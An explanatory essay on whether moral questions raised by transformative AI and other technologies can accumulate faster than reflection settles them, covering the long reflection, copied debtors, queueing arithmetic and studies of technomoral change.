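# Moral questions that arrive faster than reflection can settle them after transformative AI

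## The argument and the ideas it uses

Moral reflection is the work of finding out what is right or valuable through argument, imagined cases, experience and public debate. Several philosophers have proposed that humanity should do far more of it, with help from AI, before making irreversible choices. One difficulty is that new technology raises moral questions that nobody had reason to ask before. If this continues long enough, people may never answer them all, however good they become at answering any one of them.

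One such question is who owes a debt after the borrower has been copied. Suppose a woman borrows $10,000 from a bank, and a company later scans her brain and runs a working copy of it on a computer. The copy remembers signing the contract and spending the money. If both owe the full sum, the bank can collect $20,000 on a loan of $10,000. If they split it, anyone can reduce what they owe by making copies. With ninety-nine copies, each of the hundred debtors owes $100, and the bank has to collect from each of them. If only the woman in the original body owes the money, a scan that destroys her brain wipes out the debt. When people borrow jointly, the law lets the bank pursue any of them for the whole amount but collect it only once, and that may be the best answer here too. But that rule binds people who each agreed to the loan, and it is unclear whether the copy agreed to anything.

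No one can yet copy a human brain in this way, but copying an AI system only requires copying files. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that societies may soon have to decide which legal rights digital minds should have (minds that run on computer hardware, whether AI systems or copies of brains). The rights they consider include earning wages, holding property and making contracts. Anyone who can make a contract can borrow, so the first copied debtor might well be an AI system, and a court could face the case long before anyone scans a brain.

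Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is likely to raise many questions of this sort close together, mainly because of its effect on research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort worldwide now grows by less than 5% a year. They calculate that if current trends last until AI contributes as much research as humans do, AI's research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, with more efficient use of the systems multiplying it by about 10 and additional chips by 2.5. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down.

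To illustrate the pace, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. Oral contraceptives, genetic engineering and the internet all arrive within a few years. Each set off decades of moral argument, and in the compressed version people would have had to conduct all these arguments at once.

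### The proposal to reflect first

Most people who want to put off the largest moral choices start from the idea that present values probably contain serious mistakes. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks the reader to imagine the Romans fixing their morals in place two thousand years ago. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but still defended slavery. If people today are making errors on that scale, it would be better to leave the large questions of value to a later humanity that knows more and has AI to help it think than to make those errors permanent.

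The best-known version of this idea is the long reflection, a proposed period in which a secure humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices. William MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and the philosopher Toby Ord included it in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. *What is existential security* summarises Ord's plan, in which humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only afterwards sets about achieving its potential.

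*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, quotes Ord's central passage. Ord's ultimate aim is "a final answer" about what sort of future humanity should want. This would be the true answer if moral questions have one, and otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allows that reason may be unable to resolve some disputes, in which case the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views. A note to the passage discusses deals that would divide the galaxies among different worldviews.

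In MacAskill's version, perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years debating what is of value. They would not settle other stars during that time, and would lock in as little as possible. AI systems would do moral philosophy alongside them, producing arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience to learn from. People would make the judgements about right and wrong, at least at first. MacAskill thought it reckless simply to tell a capable AI to work out what is right and then do it.

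No one knows how long all this should take. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) quotes proposals that range from centuries (Ord) through tens of thousands of years to perhaps a million (MacAskill). Advocates can be relaxed about the number because, by their accounting, very little is lost by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, but Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, ten thousand years of thinking would reduce what humanity could reach by two millionths, and a million years would reduce it by 0.02%.

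Ord's ideal is for humanity to reach a final answer through reflection, but he thinks it can act sooner if it is confident about the broad shape of the goal before each bold and potentially irreversible step. The argument about new questions applies most directly to the ideal. Whether it also undermines the less demanding rule depends on whether the new questions are large enough to change the broad shape of the goal.

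### The argument step by step

The argument relies on three terms that need precise definitions. The first, a *settled question*, is a moral question whose answer further reflection would not change. Nobody can observe this directly without doing the further reflection, so historical cases need a rougher test. A question passes if people widely accept an answer and have stopped reopening it, as they have with the wrongness of slavery. This test can mislead, because the permissibility of slavery would have looked settled to most free citizens of Aristotle's Athens.

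A *question without precedent* is a moral question that nobody can answer by applying an already settled answer to new facts. Many new questions are not unprecedented in this sense. When email appeared, people didn't need a new moral inquiry to know that cheating someone by email was wrong, because they already knew that cheating was wrong. *Reading List Preview* makes a related point with arithmetic: someone who knows how to decide whether two and two make four or five may already know how to decide whether they make six, so an endless supply of questions need not require endless work.

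Voting rights for AI systems seem harder to settle with an existing principle. "One person, one vote" is among the most settled political principles in a democracy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each running instance of an AI had a vote, most political power would go to whichever digital minds copied themselves fastest. Hardly anyone would accept that result, presumably because the reasons for the principle depend on voters being unable to multiply at will. The copied debtor is a similar case. People will disagree about some cases (the rule for joint borrowers might cover the copy after all), and deciding whether an old answer carries over can itself take a good deal of moral argument.

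A *final verdict* is a state in which every moral question is settled and no new one will arise. A society that had settled every existing moral question would not have reached a final verdict if someone later invented a way to merge two minds, because the invention would raise new questions.

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. New technology raises moral questions without precedent.
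2. It keeps doing so, and there is no last such question.
3. Each question takes time to settle.
4. So humanity never reaches a final verdict.

This conclusion could hold even if every question were answerable and none were very hard. Humanity might settle every question it ever meets and still, at any given date, have more to come. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that technology keeps raising such questions forever. If new questions stopped arising, people would have all the time they needed to work through the rest.

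A stronger version adds a premise about speed.

5. Questions arrive faster than reflection settles them.
6. So the backlog, meaning the questions raised and not yet settled, grows.

A civilisation that always had one or two moral questions open could live comfortably with that, much as courts always have pending cases. But if the backlog grows every year, waiting until the important questions are settled before doing anything irreversible may mean waiting forever.

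The six-step argument is a reconstruction from different writers, most of whom were arguing for something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to the first premise, that new technology raises unprecedented questions. They ask what counts as death for a being that can split into diverging copies and be restored from stored data with its memories intact. They also ask how to weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical instances of one mind, and which preferences it is acceptable for makers to give the beings they create. Finally, they discuss who should own other star systems. They think a settled system would be comparatively easy to defend, so that choice could be permanent.

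They also supply much of the argument about speed. In their account, AI brings "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", while human thinking, human learning and institutional timetables do not speed up to match. They compare the situation to a century of ordinary technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But many of the decisions they have in mind concern weapons, coups or trade between rivals, where the difficulty is often practical and the moral question is old. They also describe a burst of change over a decade or so, not an endless process. They conclude that people should start preparing now.

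Ord observes more generally that humanity's power has grown enormously through technology, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He is worried there that humanity will destroy itself through immaturity, so the passage only indirectly supports the claim that moral questions pile up.

The argument's premise is that moral questions take time to settle. The closest thing to an estimate of how much time comes from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who has long argued that technology tends to advance faster than philosophy. In the discussion under his post *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) says he thinks it fairly likely that humanity will need at least a hundred years of reflection, and that for strategic purposes this hardly differs from thousands or millions. His guess is about the whole project of getting philosophy right, so it leaves open how long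 any single question would take.

The claim that new moral questions will never stop arriving has the least support. *Reading List Preview* raises questions about the unimagined culture of digital people in the 24th century and about how anyone could know that the long reflection was complete. But it does not argue that new cultures or technologies would keep producing moral problems without limit. Anyone defending the full conclusion has to argue for that premise separately.

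### Whether reflection converges at all

Someone who makes this argument can agree with the optimists that careful people, given enough time, would converge on answers to every question in a fixed set. On this argument, the whole problem is that new questions are added while people reflect. MacAskill hoped for something like this convergence, saying in 2018 that if well-informed people with vast amounts of time failed to agree, he would be more suspicious of the idea that moral questions have correct answers.

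Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, doubts in *Valence & Normativity* (2023) that even a fixed set would be safe. He starts from a model of the brain in which every thought receives a valence, a single number that registers how good or bad the thought seems. Moral reflection is then a train of such thoughts, and the brain keeps adjusting its likes and dislikes along the way. The rules of moral reflection therefore change as it proceeds, unlike the axioms of mathematics, which fix what follows from them before anyone proves a theorem. For instance, a person who first comes to like the maxim "trust your gut more" will weigh every later argument differently from someone who first came to like "think carefully".

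Byrnes infers from this that where a person ends up may depend on the order in which their thoughts came, or that they may cycle among positions that never quite satisfy them. Or each person may reach a definite but different position, because innate drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength between people, and many moral questions depend on how to trade such things off. Any resolution that a long reflection reached might then depend on its rules of debate, with no obvious way to decide which rules were correct.

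Byrnes also suspects that the change of values over generations is "more like a random walk than progress-through-time". A random walk is a path in which each step goes in a random direction. On this view, people in every century would think morality had improved, even though the changes had no overall direction, because they would judge the past by their own values.

Byrnes labels the passage containing this suspicion as low-confidence, and the reasoning is open to doubt. The lack of an obvious reason for reflection to converge is not a reason to think it won't. Public argument might also correct for some of the accidents of order and temperament that mislead a single thinker. But if Byrnes is right, people could not reach a final verdict even if technology stood still, and new questions make an existing problem worse.

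## Why answering each question eventually may never answer them all

A household that pays each of its bills within a month may still never see a day when it owes nothing, because new bills arrive before it has paid the old ones. Humanity could be in the same position with its moral questions. Two claims about them are easy to confuse:

- For every question, there is a date by which it is settled.
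- There is a date by which every question is settled.

The claims differ in the order of "every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. If S(q, t) means that question q is settled by date t, the upper claim is ∀q ∃t S(q, t) and the lower one is ∃t ∀q S(q, t). The upper claim lets each question have its own date, while the lower one requires a single date by which all of them are settled. The lower claim implies the upper one, but the reverse inference is a mistake. Optimists may make it when they conclude that humanity will eventually finish with ethics because it can settle any moral question.

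Suppose technology raises a new moral question every ten years, starting in 2030, and each takes 25 years to settle.

| Question | Raised | Settled | In 2050 | In 2060 | In 2070 | In 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2055 | open | settled | settled | settled |
| B | 2040 | 2065 | open | open | settled | settled |
| C | 2050 | 2075 | open | open | open | settled |
| D | 2060 | 2085 | – | open | open | open |
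| E | 2070 | 2095 | – | – | open | open |
| F | 2080 | 2105 | – | – | – | open |

If the table continues in this pattern forever, every question is eventually settled. But three questions are open in each of the four years shown, and at least one would be open in every later year.

With a finite list the mistake would be harmless. If the table stopped at question F, everything in it would be settled by 2105, the latest date in the column. So someone who thinks that reflection would converge on any fixed, finite set of questions is entitled to think that it would finish the set. An endless list need not have a latest date. (A fixed set could be infinite too, with one question for each possible number of copies of a mind, say. It might then have no latest date either, unless a general rule settled all the cases together.)

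Ord's "final answer" escapes the problem only if it can stay the same while the options change. It answers a single question, what sort of future humanity should want, and a single question can be settled at a particular time. But people who settled on an answer before anyone thought of merging minds would later have to ask whether a future full of merged minds was good, unless their answer was already general enough to cover it.

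The first four steps of the argument depend only on there always being another question to come, so their conclusion would follow even if people settled each question in an afternoon. The premise that questions take time to settle affects only how many are open in the meantime. If each question in the table took five years to settle instead of 25, people would have no open questions from 2035 until the next one came up five years later. Few people would then mind that they still had no final verdict.

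The philosopher Nicholas Rescher draws a similar distinction for science in *Epistemology* (2003). He uses "weak limitation" for the thesis that at every stage of inquiry there are questions nobody can answer yet, and "strong limitation" for the thesis that some questions are never answered. As Rescher points out, weak limitation is compatible with science eventually answering every question that anyone can raise today. Granting that moral reflection converges in effect denies strong limitation for ethics, but the table shows how weak limitation could still hold. Weak limitation requires an endless supply of questions, with each new one arriving before people have settled all the earlier ones.

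The backlog grows only if questions keep arriving faster than people settle them. In the table, one question arrives and one is settled each decade, so humanity is always behind, but the backlog stays the same size.

A growing backlog would not show that reflection was getting worse. Rescher imagines the number of questions growing from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 while the unresolved share falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth. The number of unresolved questions still rises, from 50 to 250 to 1,250, so the same history could justify optimism or pessimism, depending on whether one looks at the share or the number.

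### How large a steady backlog would be

When questions arrive and leave at the same average rate, a theorem about queues gives the size of the backlog. John Little proved it in 1961, and it now carries his name. As Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains, the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time that each one spends there. One of his examples is a supermarket: if 100 customers an hour come in and each stays for half an hour, there are 50 in the shop on average. For moral questions the law becomes

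backlog = arrival rate × average time to settle.

Counting in question-years shows why this is true. A question-year is one question staying open for one year. If two questions arrive each year and each takes 50 years to settle, then 200 questions arrive in a century and account for 200 × 50 = 10,000 question-years. Spread over 100 years, that comes to 100 open questions at any one time. (Some of the 200 will still be open when the century ends, but in a steady state the questions left over from the previous century make up for them.) In general, if N questions arrive in T years and account for A question-years in total, the average backlog is A/T. This equals (N/T) × (A/N), the arrival rate times the average time each question stays open.

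With invented numbers, the law gives these results:

| Case | Arrivals per year | Years to settle each | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Arrivals ten times faster | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Arrivals ten times faster, settling twice as fast | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| Both ten times faster | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The backlog of open questions depends on how much technology speeds up relative to reflection, so a technological explosion need not enlarge it. If AI made both ten times faster, the same number of questions would be open as before, and each would stay open for a tenth of the time. If technology became ten times faster and reflection only twice as fast, five times as many questions would be open.

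Little's law holds whatever order people take the questions in, and Little proves a version that is exact over any finite period, even if questions arrive in bursts. The law is this general because it is a form of bookkeeping. Someone who applies it to a known history is, in Little's words, "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business".

Forecasting with it requires knowing how the settling time changes when arrivals increase. The figure of 1,000 assumes that each question still takes 50 years when twenty arrive annually instead of two. Humanity would then eventually settle twenty questions a year, up from two. That could be realistic if most of the 50 years were spent waiting, for instance for a generation to grow up with a technology or for its effects to show, because any number of questions can wait at the same time.

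But if most of the time goes on argument, and the same philosophers, judges and voters have to conduct all the arguments, each question will get less attention and take longer. Suppose they can settle at most five questions a year. If twenty arrive each year, the backlog will grow by fifteen a year for as long as those rates last, instead of levelling off. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, since moral reflection seems to involve both waiting and argument.

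### When answers raise further questions

So far every new question has come from technology, but answers can raise questions too. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Prolegomena* that "every answer given on principles of experience begets a fresh question" (quoted in Younis 2010, *These Ultimate Springs and Principles*). He was thinking of questions such as how old and how large the world is and whether there is freedom in nature, and he wanted to show that physical explanations could never fully satisfy reason. He also thought that natural science would never be complete.

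Rescher turns Kant's remark into a general principle of question propagation, which says that answering a scientific question always opens the way to further unanswered ones. This is because people can ask a question only once they accept what it presupposes. No one in antiquity could ask how much carbon a sword contained, because no one had the concept of carbon. Each new answer can supply presuppositions for questions that made no sense before, and it can also remove the presuppositions of existing questions. When physicists gave up the luminiferous ether, the supposed medium for light, they also dropped the questions about what it was made of and how it was structured.

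Answering a moral question can raise new questions or remove existing ones. If a legislature decides that AI systems may make contracts, it then has to decide who owes the money when someone copies an AI system that has borrowed, a question that would not have come up if the legislature had said no. Once people accepted that nobody may own another person, they no longer had to ask how to divide enslaved families among a slaveholder's heirs.

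Still, Rescher states the principle only for factual questions. Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* examines Rescher's related claim that nobody can identify a particular scientific question and know that science will never answer it. The paper explicitly sets moral questions aside.

The reasons for the principle do not all apply to ethics. In science, much of the novelty comes from finding something in nature that existing concepts cannot handle. Researchers then form new concepts, which let them ask questions that nobody could have asked before. A moral answer does not by itself reveal anything new about the world. It seems to raise new questions mainly by permitting something. If the law allows people to copy minds, some will do so and will run into cases that nobody had considered. Prohibition tends to prevent such cases. If every country banned brain scanning and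 enforced the ban, the debts of copied humans would remain hypothetical, although the ban would raise a few questions of its own. Societies therefore have some control over how many questions their moral answers raise, whereas scientists cannot choose what they find in nature.

People can also settle some moral questions by agreement, which physicists cannot do with the mass of the electron. For example, there may be several fair ways to divide a debt among copies, and then it matters more that everyone knows the rule in advance than which rule it is.

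The principle may matter more for ethics indirectly, through science. If science never runs out of questions, it may never stop producing technology, and new technology raises moral questions. This gives some support to the premise that moral questions will keep arriving, but it falls well short of proving it, because a discovery may lead to no new technology, or to technology that raises only familiar moral problems.

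*Nicholas Rescher*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes to him the view that each new answer adds a presupposition for "at least one more open question". This need not mean that every answer brings its own new question, because it may take several answers together to make one new question possible. If it takes four, each answer helps open the way to a further question, as the principle requires, but there is only one new question for every four answers. If every answer did bring at least one extra question, and if this held for ethics, reflection could never reduce the backlog, even if technology stopped changing altogether, which is a far more pessimistic conclusion than the argument needs.

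### A model of the backlog

A simple model combines these effects. It has four quantities:

- λ is the number of questions that technology raises in a year.
- μ is the number that people can settle in a year.
- m is the average number of new questions that each answer raises, minus any that it dissolves.
- k is the average number of old questions that each arrival from technology reopens.

As long as there are questions waiting, the backlog changes each year by

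λ(1 + k) + mμ − μ.

Technology adds λ questions and reopens kλ old ones. People settle μ questions, and their answers add another mμ.

A question that is settled in the strict sense cannot reopen, so k counts questions that only seemed settled and then reopened. "One person, one vote" would be an example if digital minds forced people to reconsider it.

Take invented values again, with technology raising two questions a year and people able to settle five.

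| m | k | Calculation | Change in backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 + 2.5 − 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 + 3.5 − 5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 + 2.5 − 5 | +0.5 |

In all three cases people can settle five questions a year and technology raises two, but in two of the cases people fall behind because settling a question can raise others. When m is 0.5, settling one question leads on average to half a further question, settling that leads to a quarter of one, and so on. Each question from technology therefore requires 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 settlements, so two arrivals a year require four, which is within the capacity of five. When m is 0.7, the sum is about 3.3, so two arrivals require nearly seven settlements, more than people can manage. If each arrival also reopens half an old question, there are three questions a year to deal with instead of two, and at m = 0.5 they require six settlements,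 which is also too many.

More generally, when m is below 1, the backlog shrinks only if λ(1 + k)/(1 − m) is less than μ. If m is 1 or more, the descendants never die out, and the backlog grows as long as technology raises any questions. With two arrivals, a capacity of five and no reopening, the backlog shrinks only if m is below 0.6.

Nobody knows how to estimate m for moral questions even roughly, let alone closely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.7, so the model cannot predict whether the backlog would grow. But in the model, the backlog can grow even when people are able to settle questions faster than technology raises them.

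In this model, raising and settling questions faster by the same factor helps a society that is already catching up but hurts one that is falling behind. If technology raises twenty questions a year and people can settle fifty, every yearly change in the table is ten times as large. At m = 0.5 with no reopening, a backlog of 100 disappears in 20 years instead of 200. At m = 0.7, the backlog grows by five questions a year instead of one every two years.

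If technology becomes ten times faster but reflection does not, the backlog grows by 17.5 questions a year, even at m = 0.5 with no reopening. To hold it steady, people would have to settle forty questions a year instead of five.

Even if the backlog fell to zero, people would have trouble telling whether they had finished. Rescher (2012) argues in *The problem of future knowledge* that if a science could, by luck, answer every question anyone can pose, this might only reflect a lack of imagination, since further probing of nature could raise questions that nobody had been able to formulate. In *The Reach of Ignorance*, Rescher (2009) argues that people can check whether their knowledge answers their current questions, but can never establish that it will answer the ones that later grow out of them.

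This point carries over from science to ethics more easily, because it concerns what people can foresee. A society with no open moral questions might have finished reflecting, or it might be that nobody there had yet thought of, say, merging two minds. People who planned to reflect first and act afterwards would have to decide whether to begin acting without knowing which was true.

### Whether anyone can count moral questions

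The arithmetic works only if moral questions can be counted, and it is not obvious that they can. The case of the copied debtor could count as one question or several. Does the copy owe anything? Does it matter whether the copy agreed to the loan, or whether the scan destroyed the original brain? Is the answer the same for two debtors and for a hundred? Anyone could lengthen the list by dividing these questions further.

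Dividing every question equally finely doesn't change whether the backlog is shrinking. If everyone split each question into ten, ten times as many would arrive and ten times as many would leave, so a shrinking backlog would still shrink. Dividing some questions more finely than others can change the result. Suppose that in one year a question about digital minds joins the backlog and two questions about medicine leave it. The backlog has fallen by one. But someone who counts the question about digital minds as three, about debts, votes and the custody of children, will say it has risen by one.

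New questions may be especially likely to be treated this way. People keep discovering further parts of a question while they are still arguing about it, but they tend to remember an argument that ended long ago under a single heading, such as "slavery". If so, people in any period would tend to overestimate how much faster questions are arriving than they used to.

This problem weakens the claim that the backlog grows much more than the claim that there is no final verdict. The second claim needs only that there is always one more question without precedent. Splitting questions into smaller ones isn't enough to produce an endless supply of these. If an existing answer already covers all the pieces, they all have a precedent.

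Rescher doubts that anyone can measure ignorance. Once geographers knew the size of the earth, they could work out how much of it remained unexplored, but nobody knows how much there is to know, so nobody can say what share is missing. This objection applies mainly to moral questions that nobody has raised yet. The backlog contains only questions that people have already raised, which someone could at least list.

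Even a perfect list of questions would be of little use without some idea of which ones matter. Rescher says in *Epistemetrics* that some items of information are trivial and others momentous, so a mere "nose count" has little point. Counting questions has the same problem, since a thousand open questions about how copies of a person should address one another would matter less than the single question of whether copies can suffer.

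The obvious remedy is to weight each question by how bad it would be to act on the wrong answer, with extra weight if nobody could undo the action. Little's law is useful here too because, as Little shows, it applies separately to each class of items in a queue. To use invented numbers, suppose that technology raises nineteen minor questions and one major question every ten years, and that minor questions take 10 years to settle while major ones take 200. On average, 1.9 × 10 = 19 minor questions and 0.1 × 200 = 20 major ones are then open. Major questions make up only 5% of arrivals but more than half of the backlog.

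Now suppose people neglect the minor questions to concentrate on the major ones. The minor ones take 30 years instead of 10, so 57 of them are open, while the major ones take 50 years instead of 200, so only 5 are open. The backlog has grown from 39 questions to 62. But if each major question counts as much as a hundred minor ones, the weighted total has fallen from 2,019 to 557. So a society with good priorities might well have more open questions than one with bad priorities.

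The stakes might also change over time. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that the later findings of a science were worth less and less. Rescher quotes him comparing the chemist Wollaston, who made great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, with the thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own day, whose results were less interesting. If moral questions became less important in the same way, a growing backlog could be harmless. For example, if the number of open questions grew by 10% a year and the amount at stake in the average one fell by 20%, the total at stake would fall by 12% a year.

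Peirce pictured science as filling in smaller and smaller gaps. Rescher rejects this picture because new concepts keep changing the whole framework. The moral questions that technology raises do not seem to fit Peirce's picture either, at least so far. For example, whether digital minds can be wronged became a practical question only very recently, and it could concern more beings than nearly any question before it.

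Weighting questions by their stakes is also difficult, because the stakes often depend on the answer. If deleting a stored copy of a mind amounts to killing someone, then a company that deletes a million of them has done something monstrous, but if it is like deleting any other file, nothing important is at stake. People can partly get around this by using probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that deletion is killing should treat the million deletions as comparable to 10,000 deaths, which makes the question urgent well before it is settled. But someone else may put the chance at one in a billion, and the two could then disagree about whether the weighted backlog was growing, even though they were looking at the same list of open questions.

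## How technology creates moral questions and how long they stay open

To estimate its backlog of unsettled moral questions, a society would need to know how often technology raises a new one and how long people take to settle it. Nobody has measured either. But philosophers have studied how a new device leads to a moral question, and a few of the resulting arguments are old enough to put dates on.

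In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor described how a device gives people new capabilities and therefore new choices. Often no rule covers these choices, or the existing rules fit them badly. Moor called this a policy vacuum, counting both laws and personal rules of conduct as policies.

Moor thought an ethicist usually could not fill the vacuum by applying a moral theory, because people don't yet know how to describe the thing they need a policy about. He called this a conceptual muddle, and his example was the protection of computer programs. Is a program property, or is it more like an idea that nobody can own? If it is property, is it an expression, which copyright would protect, or a process, which patent law would cover? Is the machine-readable version a copy of the human-readable one? Until people answer these questions, they cannot say whether two companies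 are selling the same program.

He did not think that every wrong involving a computer was like this. Stealing computers from an office is ordinary theft. In another of his examples, a bank's programmer noticed that rounding off the interest on accounts left fractions of a cent over, and instructed the computer to pay them into his own account. The bank needed a new policy for catching people who did this, but not a new argument to show that it was stealing. So a policy vacuum can open without raising an unprecedented moral question, and counting vacuums would overestimate the number of such questions.

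Some moral questions appear only once a technology is common. For years, people had asked how efficiently computers counted votes. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to announce the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. The announcement could affect who voted, and Moor thought people now had to ask what a fair election was.

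Twenty years later, Moor turned this into a general claim in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2005), which covers genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology as well as computers. *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) summarises Moor's account of how a technology spreads. At first a few people own expensive curiosities. Then the price drops and more people use the technology, until it is cheap and affects almost everyone. More users, more types of device and more uses create more new situations, so "as technological revolutions increase their social impact, ethical problems increase".

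This claim is plausible, but it covers ethical problems of every sort, including familiar ones such as fraud by email. It also describes a technology that is still spreading. Once nearly everyone has the technology, further questions have to come from new uses or from other technologies. Moor expected people to keep finding new uses for computers, because a computer can do anything that people can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps.

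### Six ways technology changes morals

Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for changes that technology causes in moral beliefs and practices. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways this happens.

| What technology does | Example | A question that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Adds options | Ventilators keep a body going after the brain has stopped working | May doctors do this to preserve organs for donation? |
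| Changes the cost of a choice | Contraception cuts the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5% | Is sex outside marriage still wrong? |
| Makes new relationships possible | People form attachments to robots and AI systems | May someone mistreat a robot? |
| Changes what people expect of each other | Email and smartphones make employees reachable all day | Must an employee reply in the evening? |
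| Shifts power | Governments can record citizens, and citizens can film the police | How much scrutiny must each side accept? |
| Changes how people see things | Ultrasound shows parents an image of the fetus | Is the fetus already a patient? |

They do not claim the list is complete. One technology can work in several of these ways at once, and a smartphone works in nearly all of them.

Technology can also remove a moral conflict. Danaher and Sætra imagine someone whose friends are holding a birthday party and a retirement party on the same day. Before cars and good public transport, this person might have had to disappoint one of them, but now they can go to both. People also lose excuses, however. Before mobile phones, someone who was out of the house did not have to explain being unreachable. Still, estimates of how fast technology adds to the backlog should subtract the questions it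 removes, which writers on the subject rarely mention.

A technology can affect moral questions that seemed unrelated to it. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade, who argues that contraception reduced the stigma of having children outside marriage. In her account, contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable, but some unmarried couples had children anyway because they used no contraception or because it failed. The stigma faded as these births became more common.

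Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, think the list leaves out concepts, which affect every item on it. The ventilator let doctors keep a body going, but it was the new concept of brain death that allowed them to switch off the machine or remove organs. Similarly, in vitro fertilisation, which led to its first birth in 1978, made it possible for infertile couples, same-sex couples and single people to have children, and many who defended these uses appealed to a right of "reproductive autonomy". Hopster and colleagues therefore call concepts "second-order mediators", meaning that they determine what moral effect the other changes will have.

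Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of the idea that concepts shape technomoral change. The weakest is that they often do, and the middle version is that they always do. On the middle version, for instance, people can acquire a new duty to answer messages only by deciding that the word "duty" covers it. The strongest version adds that the concepts themselves have to change, or new ones have to appear, as when people begin to speak of "digital ownership" of objects in a virtual world. Hopster and colleagues find the middle version plausible, though they don't try to defend any of the three in full.

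The strongest version seems exaggerated. If it were true, precedent would rarely be enough, because each technomoral change would alter the concepts people had used to state their old answers. But the concept of ownership has expanded to cover company shares and bank balances, and nobody had to work out again whether theft was wrong. On the middle version, people always have to decide whether an old concept applies, which may be easy or very hard.

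Concepts can also hold moral change back. Someone who is sure that only human beings can have rights will see an intelligent robot as equipment, and may not think there is a moral question to discuss.

### Who becomes uncertain, and when

Many people found the moral change that followed the contraceptive pill confusing and distressing. Morals can also change without anyone reflecting on them. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) imagine a world in which people praise chastity one year, get the pill the next, and simply adjust, much as they would after moving from the country to the city. To understand why the real change was harder, they examined three cases, using personal recollections, medical journals and press reports.

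The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, raised different questions for different people. Unmarried students had to decide what they thought of casual sex. Universities had to decide whether campus health services should supply the pill. Some physicians argued that it was not a medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. Many Catholics became more accepting of it during the 1960s, while those with more authority in the Church mostly remained opposed. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of the history of white control over Black sexuality under slavery and of coercion in clinics. But they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

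The home pregnancy test reached the market in the late 1970s, and its main users were women who wanted to find out in private whether they were pregnant. Doctors, however, worried about whether women could perform the test correctly and whether the profession would lose its authority. In the case of brain death, doctors had to decide, because comatose patients could not ask for a ventilator or refuse one.

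Nickel and colleagues call this pattern differential disruption. Which moral questions a technology raises, and for whom, depends on who controls it, what expertise it requires and which social groups people belong to. This makes the questions even harder to count. In these examples, people were arguing about at least five things raised by a single technology, the pill.

People in the three cases were not mainly unsure which moral theory was correct. Even the doctors and theologians who argued about brain death did not appeal to moral theories, but were unsure how to describe the patients in front of them. If this is typical, agreement on a moral theory would not by itself settle the questions that new technology raises, though it might help. Utilitarians, for example, could skip the question of whether a patient is dead and ask which treatment would do the most good, although they would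 have to know whether the patient could still experience anything.

In all three cases, uncertainty first appears in the historical record some time after the technology became available, in some cases years later. It eventually disappears from the record, even where public controversy continues. Nickel and colleagues suggest that people may have found answers they could live with, or that the subject may have become so political that people took fixed positions and stopped inquiring. Only the first explanation would mean that the question was settled, so a debate that has gone quiet may be unfinished.

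### Which questions have no precedent

Nickel and colleagues discuss an older account in which people follow their moral routines without thinking about them until somebody breaks a norm, two routines conflict, or a new problem arises that their routines can't resolve. The questions that technology raises can be sorted in a similar way.

- New facts fall under an old rule. Some carmakers installed software that cheated emissions tests. As Nickel and colleagues observe, the public was indignant about this, not uncertain.
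- Old rules conflict. AI surveillance may help the police prevent crime, but it also invades people's privacy and may discriminate against some of them.
- A concept fails. Hillenbrink and Löhr, in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, give the examples of death, which the ventilator made hard to define, responsibility, which autonomous weapons complicate, and health, which gene editing does.

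When technology only presents new facts under an old rule, the moral question always has a precedent. When rules conflict, the question has a precedent if people have already settled which rule should give way. For example, doctors have long had to weigh their patients' privacy against danger to other people, and their answer probably carries over to an app that detects that a user is planning a murder. When a concept fails, there is usually no precedent, because the old answers all assumed that the concept worked.

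It isn't always obvious at first whether facts alone can settle a question or people must also decide something. Surgeons have always accepted that they may take a heart only from someone who is dead. After ventilators came into use, people had to decide what would count as death before doctors could determine whether each patient was dead. The question could have looked purely factual because the rule about taking hearts had not changed.

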